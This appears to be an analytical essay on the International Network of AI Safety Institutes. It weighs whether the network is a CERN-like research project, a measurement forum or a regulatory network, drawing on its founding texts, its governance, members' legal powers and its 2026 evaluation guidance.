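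The objection is much weaker against a project like CERN, because its convention names a field of research and a set of machines, and the scientists who use the machines pursue many different questions. In 2025 the four large experiments at its main accelerator published 253 physics papers, and smaller experiments published another 157. CERN's members can agree that the accelerators are worth paying for without agreeing on which discovery matters most. An AI safety project could similarly give researchers with competing ideas the same computers and models. The institutes could also choose a narrower subject, such as how to measure whether a model can carry out a cyber-attack. Specialists disagree about that too, but they can at least run the same test and compare results.

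Another problem with taking CERN as the model is that its member states own the accelerators, whereas companies own most of the leading AI models. A government laboratory could buy computers, but it would still depend on those companies for much of what it studied.

### What the members already do together

Research has been one of the network's declared purposes from the beginning. In the Seoul statement of May 2024, governments said they wanted to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety", as CSIS reported. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) listed research first among the four priorities at the network's launch. Members were to work with the scientific community on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share their main findings. At the launch, they also announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST. In December 2025, they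 added "Science" to the network's name and committed to a greater shared focus on the science of measurement and evaluation, according to the UK government.

The network's members also run experiments together. In one joint exercise, they tested the same AI models under an agreed method and compared how well the models followed safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and six other members took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Australia brought in researchers from its national science agency. Members publish such results as joint work, much as scientists from several universities write a paper together. Testing in many languages also suits cooperation, because no single institute is likely to have fluent speakers of all of them.

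The members have begun to agree on which questions about evaluation remain open. In 2026 they published a document on good practice in evaluation, which the UK AI Security Institute (2026) presented as part of their effort to advance the science. One open question is how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it. The same model may behave differently once a company has connected it to a web browser, a memory and a customer's files. Members agree on the need to evaluate the whole system, but not yet on the best way to do it. As coordinator for 2026, the UK AI Security Institute planned to turn what members had learned into more detailed work. The shared questions could become a research programme if members divided them among themselves.

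Ho and colleagues also expected the American and British governments to start an AI Safety Project, and both countries' institutes have led the network. But the same two governments might well have led a regulatory body or a discussion forum. The United States is not listed as a participant in the multilingual exercise. Ho and colleagues also expected companies and civil society groups to help lead the Project, and these are not members of the network.

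Joint experiments are the best evidence that the network is the start of a joint research project, but scientists often run an experiment together without founding an organization. Two university laboratories that test the same drug, pay their own costs and publish one paper have done joint research, but they have not set up a joint research project like CERN. The institutes' exercises would be stronger evidence if each one built on the last under a common plan, or if members had contributed resources to them that any other member could use.

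CERN also began modestly. Kowarski, in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, describes a planning stage and then an interim stage. The physicist Louis de Broglie sent a message to a European cultural conference in 1949, and UNESCO passed a resolution in 1950. European governments set up a council of representatives in February 1952. The convention followed in 1953 and took effect in September 1954. The network is two years old and might still be in its planning stage.

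On a closer look, the history supports this case less well, because the council of 1952 had the task of "planning an international laboratory". In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced a new phase of international cooperation, but no laboratory or common research budget. Bank supervisors could move gradually from exchanging information to writing standards, but a joint laboratory is harder to reach gradually because governments have to approve the money for it at some point.

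### Looser forms of joint research

A joint project can be less centralised than CERN. *International AI Institutions* names LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, as a promising example that the literature on AI had overlooked. LIGO's two main detectors, both in the United States, measure tiny distortions of space from events such as black hole collisions. Scientists in many countries work on the data through the LIGO Scientific Collaboration while employed by their own universities and institutes. They share instruments, data and a programme of work without needing a treaty like CERN's. The AI safety institutes could copy this arrangement by putting full records of their tests, including every answer a model gave, into a common database that all members could analyse.

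Charlotte Stix's proposal for a European AI "megaproject" is looser than CERN in another way, because affiliated laboratories would do most of the research. A central headquarters would oversee the collaboration and provide whatever is cheaper to supply at scale. The institutes already look rather like the affiliated laboratories. They would still need the headquarters, or at least something it would supply to all of them, such as computing power.

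Two other proposals in the same review are closer to the existing network. Researchers at Stanford University recommended a Multilateral AI Research Institute for the United States and like-minded allies, with a founding agreement on research practices. It would promote scientific exchange and joint research, and might also help coordinate policy. Fischer and Wenger proposed a neutral hub that would do basic research, study AI's risks to society, develop norms and good practice, and train researchers. Like-minded states could start it, but it should eventually be open to all. The network's work on research, guidance and inclusion resembles several of these tasks, and most of its members are allies. However, both proposals were for an institution in which researchers would work on a common programme, whereas the network has so far mainly connected existing institutions.

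These looser models make it more plausible that the network is the start of a joint research project, because they don't require a single campus with thousands of employees. Even CERN has almost five times as many users as staff, so most of its researchers work for other institutions. But all of these models involve more than regular contact between laboratories. If the definition were relaxed further to include any group of institutes that sometimes publish together, a great many academic partnerships would qualify, and we would learn little about the network by calling it a joint research project.

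### What the network would need

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), published by the AI policy think tank IAPS before the members first met, listed joint funding, a secretariat and the possible inclusion of AI companies as unsettled. Of these, joint funding matters most to the case that the network is the start of a joint research project. Companies could take part in research without becoming members.

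To qualify as a joint research project, the network would need most of the following:

- a research programme for several years, with members dividing the work between them
- agreed contributions of money, staff, computing power or other resources
- equipment, data or access to models that all participating members can use
- a council, director or lead institute that can assign work and change the plan when an experiment fails
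- agreements under which developers give access to the project's researchers, and not just to one national institute

The first three are nearly essential. A treaty, a single site and permanent international staff would make the project stronger, but LIGO's scientists collaborate without all of these. Not every member would have to join, either. CERN's convention lets states choose among programmes as long as they take part in at least one of the basic ones.

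A joint research project can be small. Suppose five institutes each contributed £2 million and two researchers to a three-year study of capability elicitation. Their £10 million and ten researchers would be far less than CERN has, but the study would still be a joint research project if they used the money for shared computing, negotiated access to models together and let one research director assign the work. It would not be one if each institute spent its £2 million on its own experiments and presented the results at the next meeting.

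## The case that it is a forum for measurement methods

If the network exists to help its members measure AI in comparable ways, it needs neither regulatory powers nor a shared laboratory. Each institute can keep its own staff and budget, and the members meet to agree on how to run a test and how to interpret its scores. This is the least ambitious interpretation of the network and the closest to its members' own descriptions.

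### How members and researchers describe it

When they founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the members called themselves "technical organisations" and hoped for "a common technical understanding" of AI's risks and ways to reduce them. They planned cautiously, saying they would work towards common practices for testing, and might run joint tests and share results from domestic tests "as appropriate".

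Later descriptions of the network are narrower. When the members took the new name in December 2025, they wanted to build internationally recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two months later they published a list of points they agreed on, including that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In the US, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* similarly presents the network's output as practices and open questions for measuring AI capabilities.

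The members have described the network as technical from the start, and more narrowly over time. Their statements are not decisive, because they may have political reasons to describe their work modestly. Someone who sees the network as an early regulator could also reasonably cite the founding statement, which had the broader aim of supporting the adoption of "interoperable principles and best practices".

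Outside researchers had a similar view of the institutes before the network first met. The Centre for Future Generations wrote that they "will only guide regulation, not make it". Araujo and colleagues stressed that the institutes lacked regulatory powers. They thought evaluations helped governments cooperate by giving decision-makers a shared language, and were useful because a pass or a fail should lead to an action chosen in advance. If the network is a forum for methods, governments and companies take that action.

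### Whether it is an informal intergovernmental organisation

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos call loose coalitions of states such as the G7 "informal IGOs" (intergovernmental organisations). The network fits that description.

The political scientists Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, define an informal intergovernmental organisation more strictly, as a high-level association of at least three states. Its members state what they expect of one another, but not in a treaty, and they meet repeatedly without a secretariat or other permanent body. The network's mission statement satisfies the condition about shared expectations, and its members have met repeatedly. The definition also allows for the United Kingdom's role as coordinator, since the G20 relies on whichever country holds the chair.

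The network fits the "high-level" criterion less well. Vabulas and Snidal mean people who can make political commitments for their state, such as ministers or ambassadors. They care about authority more than titles, so they include central bank governors but leave out networks of lower-level officials who mostly settle technical questions. The network was launched by the heads of the institutes, who can commit their staff to running a test but usually cannot commit their country to blocking a model that fails it. The AI summits, where national leaders adopted the Seoul statement, come closer to the definition. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) anticipates a similar division of labour, in which the institutes harmonise their evaluations and the summits deal with general policy.

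On the stricter definition, then, the network is one of Slaughter's government networks and not an informal intergovernmental organisation. The distinction has limited importance because informal bodies can do very different things. The Missile Technology Control Regime has no treaty, yet its 35 members have to follow a common export policy for a detailed list of items, which is much closer to regulation than to a discussion of methods. The network's lack of a treaty is therefore weak evidence that it is a measurement forum, and the case has to rest on the work the network does.

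### How measurement laboratories check one another

The closest analogy is with national measurement laboratories. The analogy does not come from the network's members, though two of them have ties to metrology, the science of measurement. The American institute is part of NIST, and the national Laboratory for Metrology and Testing was one of the two parent bodies of France's 2024 AI evaluation centre.

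If two countries' laboratories disagree slightly about the length of a millimetre, a steel part may pass inspection at the factory in one country and fail when a customer in the other measures it. To find such differences, several laboratories measure the same object. Each reports a result and an uncertainty, the margin within which it expects the true value to lie, usually with about 95% confidence. The organisers compare each result with a reference value, which may come from a laboratory with especially good equipment.

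The standard score, explained in isobudgets' *How to Calculate Normalized Error*, a guide for calibration laboratories, is:

E = (x_lab − x_ref) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

x_lab is the laboratory's result, x_ref is the reference value, and U_lab and U_ref are their stated uncertainties. The numerator is the difference between the two results, and the denominator combines the uncertainties by adding their squares, because independent errors partly cancel. If E is between −1 and 1, the results agree. If its size is above 1, the stated uncertainties are unlikely to explain the difference, and the laboratory should look for a cause.

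### An invented example with refusal rates

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, two AI safety institutes want to know how often the same AI model refuses harmful requests. Each draws 400 requests at random from the same large pool and counts the refusals. A third institute has already measured a reference value with 1,600 requests.

For a refusal rate p measured on n requests, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Institute A finds a rate of 83% on 400 requests, so its margin is 1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17/400), or 3.7 percentage points.

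| | Requests | Refusal rate | Uncertainty (points) | Gap from reference (points) | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1,600 | 80% | 2.0 | | |
| Institute A | 400 | 83% | 3.7 | +3 | 0.71 |
| Institute B | 400 | 72% | 4.4 | −8 | −1.66 |

Institute A's score is 3/√(3.7² + 2.0²) = 3/4.21 = 0.71, so its result agrees with the reference. Institute B's score is −8/√(4.4² + 2.0²) = −8/4.83 = −1.66, which is too far from zero to attribute to chance.

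Institute B checks its records and finds 24 answers in which the model gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. It had counted these as failures to refuse, while the others counted such answers as refusals. If Institute B adopts the others' rule, its refusal rate rises to 78% and its score becomes −0.44. The three institutes would then agree, but arguably on the worse rule, because part of the instructions may be enough to cause harm. The comparison revealed a difference in method that nobody had noticed, but it did not show which method was better.

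A careless institute could also get a good score by reporting a large uncertainty. If Institute B had tested only 50 requests and found the same 72%, its uncertainty would have been 12.4 points and its score only −0.64. The organisers would therefore have to check the size of each uncertainty as well as E. They would also want the uncertainty to cover more than the choice of requests, since an AI model that grades the answers also makes mistakes.

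### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI model may vary more between laboratories than a steel block does, because two companies can host the same model with different settings, which may materially change its capabilities. The network, now called NAAIMES for short, therefore advises evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to record which provider they used. It also advises them to report uncertainty, which is needed to calculate E. However, the guidance does not cover refusal tests or how to interpret results, so the invented exercise goes somewhat beyond what members have agreed on.

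Secrecy is another difficulty. Laboratories can usually tell each other exactly how they measured a block. According to the AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute argued in 2026 that AI evaluations should be as open as possible, except for dangerous material such as test data on chemical and biological weapons. Publishing test questions can also spoil them, because a developer may then train a model on them. Institutes that cannot share their questions will find it harder to work out why their results differ.

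The deeper problem is that evaluators, unlike laboratories measuring length, often disagree about what they are trying to measure. According to *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI evaluation makes little use of metrology and produces many results that cannot be compared. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise describes current methods as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision, and often poor at capturing abstract traits such as a tendency to deceive. These criticisms give governments a good reason to want a forum on methods. They also mean that the institutes have much less settled science to work with than metrologists do, and that close agreement between their scores might only reflect a shared mistake.

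Finally, each laboratory in such a comparison has to take its own measurements. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the leading institutes ran the models in all three of the network's published joint tests, and that Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. Some other members also ran tests. An institute that only translates questions or grades answers contributes expertise, but it does not produce a second measurement to compare with the leader's. That division of labour is closer to a shared experiment than to laboratories checking one another's results.

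### Measurement has its own treaty

Cooperation in measurement can be formal. In 1875 governments signed the Metre Convention, a treaty that created a permanent, jointly funded bureau of weights and measures near Paris, now known as the BIPM.

The system also has a formal arrangement for mutual recognition. An international committee drew it up under authority from the convention, for the directors of national measurement institutes to sign, according to *The essential points of the BIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)*, a summary from NSAI, Ireland's standards body. Thirty-eight states and two international organisations joined in 1999, and by January 2021 the arrangement covered 258 institutes (BIPM, *Revised CIPM MRA documents*, 2021). To gain this recognition, a country's institutes have to take part successfully in comparisons and go through a rigorous peer review, according to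 *International recognition*.

One purpose of the arrangement is to give governments a sound technical basis for agreements on trade and regulation. Metrologists can therefore be very important to regulation without being regulators. If a country limits lead in drinking water, metrologists can settle how to measure the lead while legislators choose the limit. AI institutes and lawmakers could divide the work in the same way.

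This history supports the idea that measurement is a distinct kind of international work, but it also suggests that the network has little formal structure by comparison. Metrologists have a treaty, a jointly funded bureau and an arrangement for recognising each other's certificates. The network's mission statement provides for none of these. Calling the network a metrology system for AI would be an exaggeration, even if its members are trying to solve a similar problem.

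### Whether "neither" only means unfinished

One might object that the network is neither only because governments have not finished building it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats the network as one phase of a larger plan and compares the institutes' evaluations to the IAEA's nuclear safeguards. *International AI Institutions* mentions that informal bodies can gradually become formal. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade slowly became the World Trade Organization, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith have suggested a similar route for an international AI organisation.

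Such growth is possible but far from typical. Of the 149 informal organisations that Vabulas and Snidal followed up to 2017, 36 (24%) had become more formal: 21 gained a secretariat, four a treaty, and 11 both. For those 11, the process took over 20 years on average. Another 19 had ceased to exist, and the remaining 94 were still informal, at an average age of 19 years. These numbers are only a rough guide, because some of the 94 may become formal later and the data exclude technical networks like that of the institutes. Still, they suggest that states often choose informality because it suits them, and not as a first step towards a more formal organisation.

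The term "a forum for measurement methods" implies a particular kind of work as well as a lack of powers or a budget, which weakens the objection. The members should run the same tests separately, compare the results along with their uncertainties, and revise the method when the results disagree. This work is useful even if no regulator or joint laboratory ever follows, just as a reliable test for lead is useful in a country that has not yet set a limit. The network would be more than a forum if its members agreed to keep failing models off their markets or put their researchers under a common director. If they went on publishing advice without checking one another's results, it would still be a forum about measurement, but a weak system for measuring.

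## Whether the network makes rules that members must follow

The network's founding texts and published guidance do not oblige members to do anything. This counts against calling it a regulatory network but does not rule it out, because the decisions of the Basel Committee, a regulatory network of bank supervisors, have no legal force either. It matters more whether members could turn a common standard into rules for AI companies in their own countries. Only one of the ten bodies in the network is currently a regulator itself.

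### What the founding texts commit members to

International lawyers decide whether a document is a treaty mainly by whether the states intended it to bind them, which they judge from its wording more than its title. CERN's convention is a clear example of a treaty, since it requires that each member state "shall contribute" to the organisation's costs. The UK government's published text of the May 2024 Seoul statement contains no "shall". The leaders "affirm", "commend", "acknowledge" and "recognise", and they express a "shared intent to take steps toward fostering" a common scientific understanding of AI safety. A government could have that intent and take no steps without breaching the statement.

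The leaders then list what the steps "may include". Some items are fairly ambitious: sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring harms and safety incidents, creating evaluations together, and setting up shared technical resources. They also intended to "report progress", but did not say to whom.

The statement is an annex to the broader Seoul Declaration, which the UK government also published. The declaration gives the regulatory reading a little support. In it, governments backed the creation of AI safety institutes and other institutions, "including supervisory bodies", and said they would strive to promote cooperation by "nurturing networks between these organizations". They were therefore open to having regulators in such networks, but the cooperation they described was on safety research and best practices, not supervision.

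The mission statement that the institutes adopted six months later describes the work in more detail but is no more binding. The text on each of the four areas begins with "We plan" and includes either "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The members also act "in line with our mandates", so an institute gains no powers by joining. If the British institute found that a new model gave real help with making a pathogen and told none of the other members, it would not have broken the mission statement, under which members share the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate". It might have good reasons for not telling them. IAPS pointed out in 2024 that governments may not want to share results that touch on national security, and that companies may be less willing to allow testing if the results will be passed on.

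The mission statement leaves out some of what the leaders wanted in Seoul. They had hoped that common scientific assessments would "guide and align" national policies, and they had mentioned incident monitoring. The institutes instead wrote about "technical alignment" on research, testing and guidance. This change was sensible, since the head of a testing institute usually has no authority to align national policies, but it moved the network further from regulation.

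Neither text contains a voting rule, a budget, a procedure for settling disputes, or a process for joining or leaving. The lack of a disputes procedure is unimportant because members have no obligations that could be disputed. The lack of a voting rule could matter more. If nine members wanted to publish a testing standard in the network's name and the tenth objected, the founding texts would not settle whether the nine could go ahead.

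The members came closest to a substantive commitment in a joint statement on risk assessment, which they announced at the launch. According to NIST, they agreed to establish a shared scientific basis for assessing the risks of advanced AI, and said that assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. It would be hard to show that an assessment was not "comprehensive" without a list of what it had to include. The members also recognised that each works in its own context, which leaves room for a good deal of variation.

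### How members run the network

When NIST announced that the American institute would be the first chair, the members had not yet settled the network's governance, structure or how often it would meet, and planned to discuss these at the first meeting. In December 2025, when the network took its new name, the UK became "Network Coordinator". The UK government described the role in general terms, as helping to shape work on rigorous ways of measuring AI. UK AISI referred to the UK's role as coordinator "in 2026", which may mean that the role rotates, but neither the government nor UK AISI explained in its announcement how members chose the UK or how long its term lasts.

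The heads of the institutes also meet. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) refers to a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 where directors discussed how to test complete AI applications. That meeting took place alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and the members met in Seoul in July 2026 alongside another, the International Conference on Machine Learning. These venues fit a scientific forum, but they are also convenient because many of the people the institutes want to talk to are already there.

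As of November 2024, the network had no secretariat. IAPS reported that the British and American institutes did the work of one, with help from other agencies such as the US State Department. Later announcements mention a coordinator but no secretariat, so Britain probably does most of this work now.

Before the first meeting, CSIS and IAPS both gave advice on how to organise the network. Its members seem to have taken little of the advice that would have required a formal agreement:

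| Advice in 2024 | Source | Public position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Core, associate and observer members, with votes for core members only | IAPS | Ten members and no announced tiers |
| A small secretariat, with permanent American and British staff and one to three rotating places | IAPS | A national coordinator |
| More influence for members that contribute more | CSIS | No published voting rules, but the United States and then Britain in the leading role |
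| A statement of goals, perhaps with a list of the specific risks to test | CSIS | A mission statement with four areas of work and no list of risks |
| Working groups, some permanent and some for single projects | IAPS | Joint projects that some members lead |

CSIS described the network's original arrangement as horizontal, with decisions by consensus or by opting in. Opting in suits joint tests, because an institute with no Swahili speakers can leave a Swahili test to others. Regulating this way is much harder, since a country that wants to attract AI companies with lenient rules can stay out. A regulatory network can still work by consensus, as the Basel Committee does.

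IAPS thought the network was "better conceptualized as a gathering of various different entities" than as an entity of its own, and wanted it to become more formal. But even the version IAPS proposed would not have been a regulator. IAPS wrote that the network was not a standard-setting body, though it could build agreement on good practice that standard-setters might use later. IAPS also wanted the network to avoid the question of how much AI risk is acceptable, because this is a matter of values more than evidence. A regulator has to answer that question to decide when a test result is bad enough to require action.

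### Why the missing treaty settles little

The network has no treaty, but neither does the Basel Committee, which is a regulatory network. The lack of a treaty is better evidence that the network is not like CERN, because it would be difficult to run a jointly funded laboratory for decades on a statement of intent.

Unlike the network's mission statement, the Basel Committee's charter commits members to putting common standards into domestic rules by a deadline. No court can enforce this commitment, but a member that misses the deadline has plainly broken it.

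Ten directors could remove this difference at their next meeting by adding a similar sentence to the mission statement, but most of them could not keep the promise. A bank supervisor who agrees to an 8% capital rule can usually make banks follow it. If the director of the British institute agreed that no model should go on sale in Britain without passing a certain test, Parliament would have to pass a law before that rule could take effect.

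Some of Basel's members cannot act alone either. In the European Union, the committee's capital standards take effect through legislation that the European Parliament and national governments adopt. An AI institute would therefore not need to be a regulator itself if it had a reliable connection to a domestic body that can bind companies and normally follows what the institute has agreed abroad. The main difference between the network and Basel is thus whether their members can bind companies themselves or have such a connection.

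### Which members can bind AI companies

In 2024, CSIS found that the EU's AI Office was the only body in the network with a regulatory role, and IAPS made the same point. Several members have passed AI laws or begun to apply them since then:

| Member | Position of companies that develop advanced models | Who can act against them |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Legal duties under the AI Act, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission, through the AI Office |
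| South Korea | Legal duties under the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, with fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) | The science ministry |
| Japan | A duty to cooperate with the government under a 2025 law that has no fines | Ministries, which can investigate and give advice |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law, and voluntary testing by the institute | Existing regulators, each in its own field |
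| United States | No federal law on frontier models, and voluntary testing by CAISI | No federal AI regulator |

The EU has by far the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and order the developer to reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, it can restrict the model or take it off the EU market. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start using these powers, so its AI Office spent most of the network's first two years without them. It is too early to tell whether the office will use the network's methods when it investigates a company.

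The AI Act required the AI Office to prepare codes of practice on how developers should deal with "systemic" risks. In 2024, CSIS thought the office might draw on the network's work if that work was mature enough in time. This gave the United States a reason to take part, because almost all of the companies concerned are American. But the EU published the safety chapter of its code in July 2025, a year before the network completed its first guide, so the chapter could not draw on the finished guide.

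South Korean law requires companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce the risks, and the science ministry can investigate them and order corrections. The same law provides a basis for the Korean AI Safety Institute, which belongs to a government research institute and cannot issue these orders. Such an indirect connection to a regulator could make an institute part of a regulatory network even without powers of its own. The connection is still weak, because the fines are tiny for a large AI company and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any. The ministry also has not publicly committed to applying what the institute agrees with its foreign partners.

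Japan's institute has less regulatory power to draw on, because Japanese law lets the government investigate and advise companies but not fine those that ignore its advice. Britain's institute still depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. In principle, the EU and South Korea could already form a two-member regulatory network within the larger forum.

### The American member

CAISI matters more than most members because it is based in the country with most of the leading AI companies. It changed its name in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers,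 helps industry write voluntary standards, and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons. It also represents American interests abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

This last duty is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network is becoming a regulatory network, because one of its most important members has instructions to resist some of the rules that such a network might produce. National self-interest can also lead a country to support common rules. American officials had their own banks in mind when they pressed for common capital rules in the 1980s, because they wanted Japanese banks to face stricter rules. CAISI, however, is supposed to protect American companies from foreign rules.

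The instruction does not necessarily rule out all common standards. At the network's launch, NIST said that the United States hoped to "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". A single test that ten countries accept is less of a burden for a company than ten different tests, so an American official could support harmonisation in order to limit regulation. CAISI is also supposed to work for American dominance of international standards, which gives it a reason to keep taking part. But that goal would probably lead it to advocate light, voluntary standards.

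CAISI does not yet have its own statute, although a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would give it one and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It is also unclear who directs CAISI. Citing The Information, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A foreign institute that agreed a testing method with CAISI could not be sure that CAISI's current supervisors would stand by it.

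The House bill might make CAISI a steadier partner by giving it a legal basis and a budget, but these alone would not give it power over companies. The largest obstacle to calling the network regulatory would remain unless Congress created a federal AI regulator and that regulator adopted methods CAISI had agreed on with other institutes.

### How much China's absence matters

China is the largest AI power outside the network. IAPS suggested admitting China as an associate member, or particular Chinese researchers, university centres or laboratories as observers. Either would have allowed cooperation on safety without giving China a vote. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, had hinted at inviting Chinese scientists to the first meeting.

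China's absence from the network limits what the members could achieve with common rules. If they all required developers to test models for help with biological weapons, a Chinese company could still release an untested model with downloadable weights, and people in member countries could copy it. The members could ban the model from their markets, as the EU's law allows, but it is difficult to recall a file that is already on thousands of computers. CAISI tests some Chinese models outside the network, and has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. But its official page lists such work under "adversary" systems, so an invitation to China does not seem close.

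The network could still be a regulatory one without China as a member. A group of countries can regulate companies in its own markets without including every country that has such companies. China joined the Basel Committee only in 2009, for example, more than twenty years after the first capital accord.

### The consensus points of February 2026

If the network were starting to make rules, its members' joint publications would probably show signs of it. In February 2026 the members released eight points of agreement on evaluations and five open questions, based on discussions in San Diego. The points, as UK AISI lists them, are sensible and very general. Evaluators should know why they are running an evaluation. They should check the quality of their results even when money is short, describe each evaluation separately, state their uncertainty, and make the main findings understandable to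 non-specialists. They should also consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures, because its safeguards may work less well in some of them.

These points are useful for planning an evaluation, but few would help a regulator decide whether a developer had done enough. For example, one point is that evaluators should estimate a model's performance realistically. Depending on the purpose, this can mean the best performance testers can obtain or the performance ordinary users will see. A regulator would have to choose one, but the members left the choice to the evaluator.

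The open questions are more revealing:

- whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", meaning an account of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm
- what evaluators should do first when they lack time and money
- what information they should share and what they should withhold
- how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be
- how to test a complete AI system and not only the model inside it

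A standard report form is one of the first things a group of regulators would need, since they could not otherwise compare what companies send them. The network's members agreed that templates could be useful, but not on how strict to make them. Their disagreement is understandable, because evaluations differ a great deal and a strict form designed for multiple-choice tests would suit other kinds badly.

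The American account is also more reserved than the British one. NIST called the result a "preliminary consensus" and stressed how much of it reflected CAISI's existing work. It added that CAISI takes part in the network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and would continue to advocate for American interests there.

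Individual members then wrote papers on three of the questions, which the AI Security Institute summarised in July. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete systems. France's institute, INESIA, wrote about working with limited resources. It recommended that evaluators first establish who will use a result and which results would change that person's next step, and then start with light tests to see whether a more thorough one is worthwhile. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, ISED, asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the methods, the exact model or system, and the uncertainty. These papers are national contributions to a discussion, and no other member has to accept them.

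### What the July 2026 guide tells evaluators to do

The network's closest thing to a standard is a 20-page guide to automated evaluations of large language models, which the members completed in July 2026. In an automated evaluation, software, often another language model, grades the model's answers. NAAIMES wrote the guide for "third-party evaluators", organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It is not addressed to developers or regulators, and it does not require the institutes to work in a particular way.

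The guide takes an evaluator through the work roughly as follows:

1. Decide what the evaluation is for, and define exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose existing tests that fit this purpose. Check that they are not too easy for the best models, and that the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.
3. Write down the procedure, including the questions, the prompts, the model's settings and the scoring.
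4. Improve the prompts and settings on one set of questions, and take the final score from another.
5. Start with small trial runs, then run the full evaluation and keep complete records.
6. Read the records for errors, for cheating and for signs that the model has noticed it is being tested. Report the result with its uncertainty.

The guide's most precise advice is in the fourth step. Following the proportions that the members suggest, an evaluator with 200 chemistry questions could use 4 for first experiments, 150 to find the prompt that works best and 46 for the final score. If it tried twenty prompts on all 200 questions and reported the highest score, part of that score would be luck, because some prompt was bound to suit those particular questions. The members describe this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation.

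Separating the questions widens the margin of error. If the model answers about 60% correctly, the 95% margin is around 14 percentage points on 46 questions, compared with 7 points on all 200. A researcher can simply report a wide margin, but a regulator who had to stop any model that scored above 65% would find it much harder to act on a result of 60%, give or take 14 points. The members say that their percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more, but they do not set a minimum number.

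Two evaluators can also follow the guide and get very different results. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a hard question correctly on each attempt. An evaluator who allows one attempt per question will find a success rate of about 10%. One who allows ten attempts, and counts a question as solved if any of them succeeds, will find about 65% if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Both methods are acceptable under the guide as long as each evaluator chooses the one that suits the purpose and documents it. This is good scientific advice, since the two methods measure different things. But regulators who wanted to apply a common threshold would have to fix the number of attempts.

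The guide also leaves out most of the tests that matter for severe risks, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents that use tools over long tasks, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous that they otherwise could not. The members chose automated tests first because new evaluators are likely to start with them. They may deal with some of the other tests later, and the AI Security Institute expects agents to get particular attention next.

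The 2026 guide also explicitly excludes the interpretation of test results, although this was the only example members gave in their 2024 mission statement of the guidance they planned. An evaluator can learn from the guide how to produce a sound score, but not whether that score is alarming. Advice on interpretation would bring the members' guidance closest to regulation, and they have not yet issued it. They may have found it hard enough to agree on methods, or thought interpretation was too close to policy.

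### How the guide relates to NIST's draft, and who has adopted it

The guide draws heavily on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. CAISI published the first draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft describes preliminary, voluntary practices for technical staff at companies that build or use AI and for outside evaluators. Its three main parts cover choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The network's guide follows the first two parts closely and repeatedly refers readers to the draft for more detail. It has no section matching the third, although it includes some advice on records and uncertainty. It also gives outside evaluators more specific help with capability elicitation than the draft does.

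In Basel, the committee agrees on a text and member countries then turn it into national rules. The network instead based an international text on a national draft that was still open to revision when it began building on it. The 1988 Basel capital accord also followed a joint proposal that American and British regulators had made the year before, so starting from national work is not necessarily a sign of weakness. But the accord then became a requirement for member countries, while the network has so far given its guide to evaluators as advice.

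There is no public sign that any regulator or standards body has adopted the guide. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) presents it as help for organisations that assess models and does not require anyone to use it. The United States has separately been preparing a contribution to formal standards. NIST (2025) published an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing, an early text meant to fit with ISO and IEC standards.

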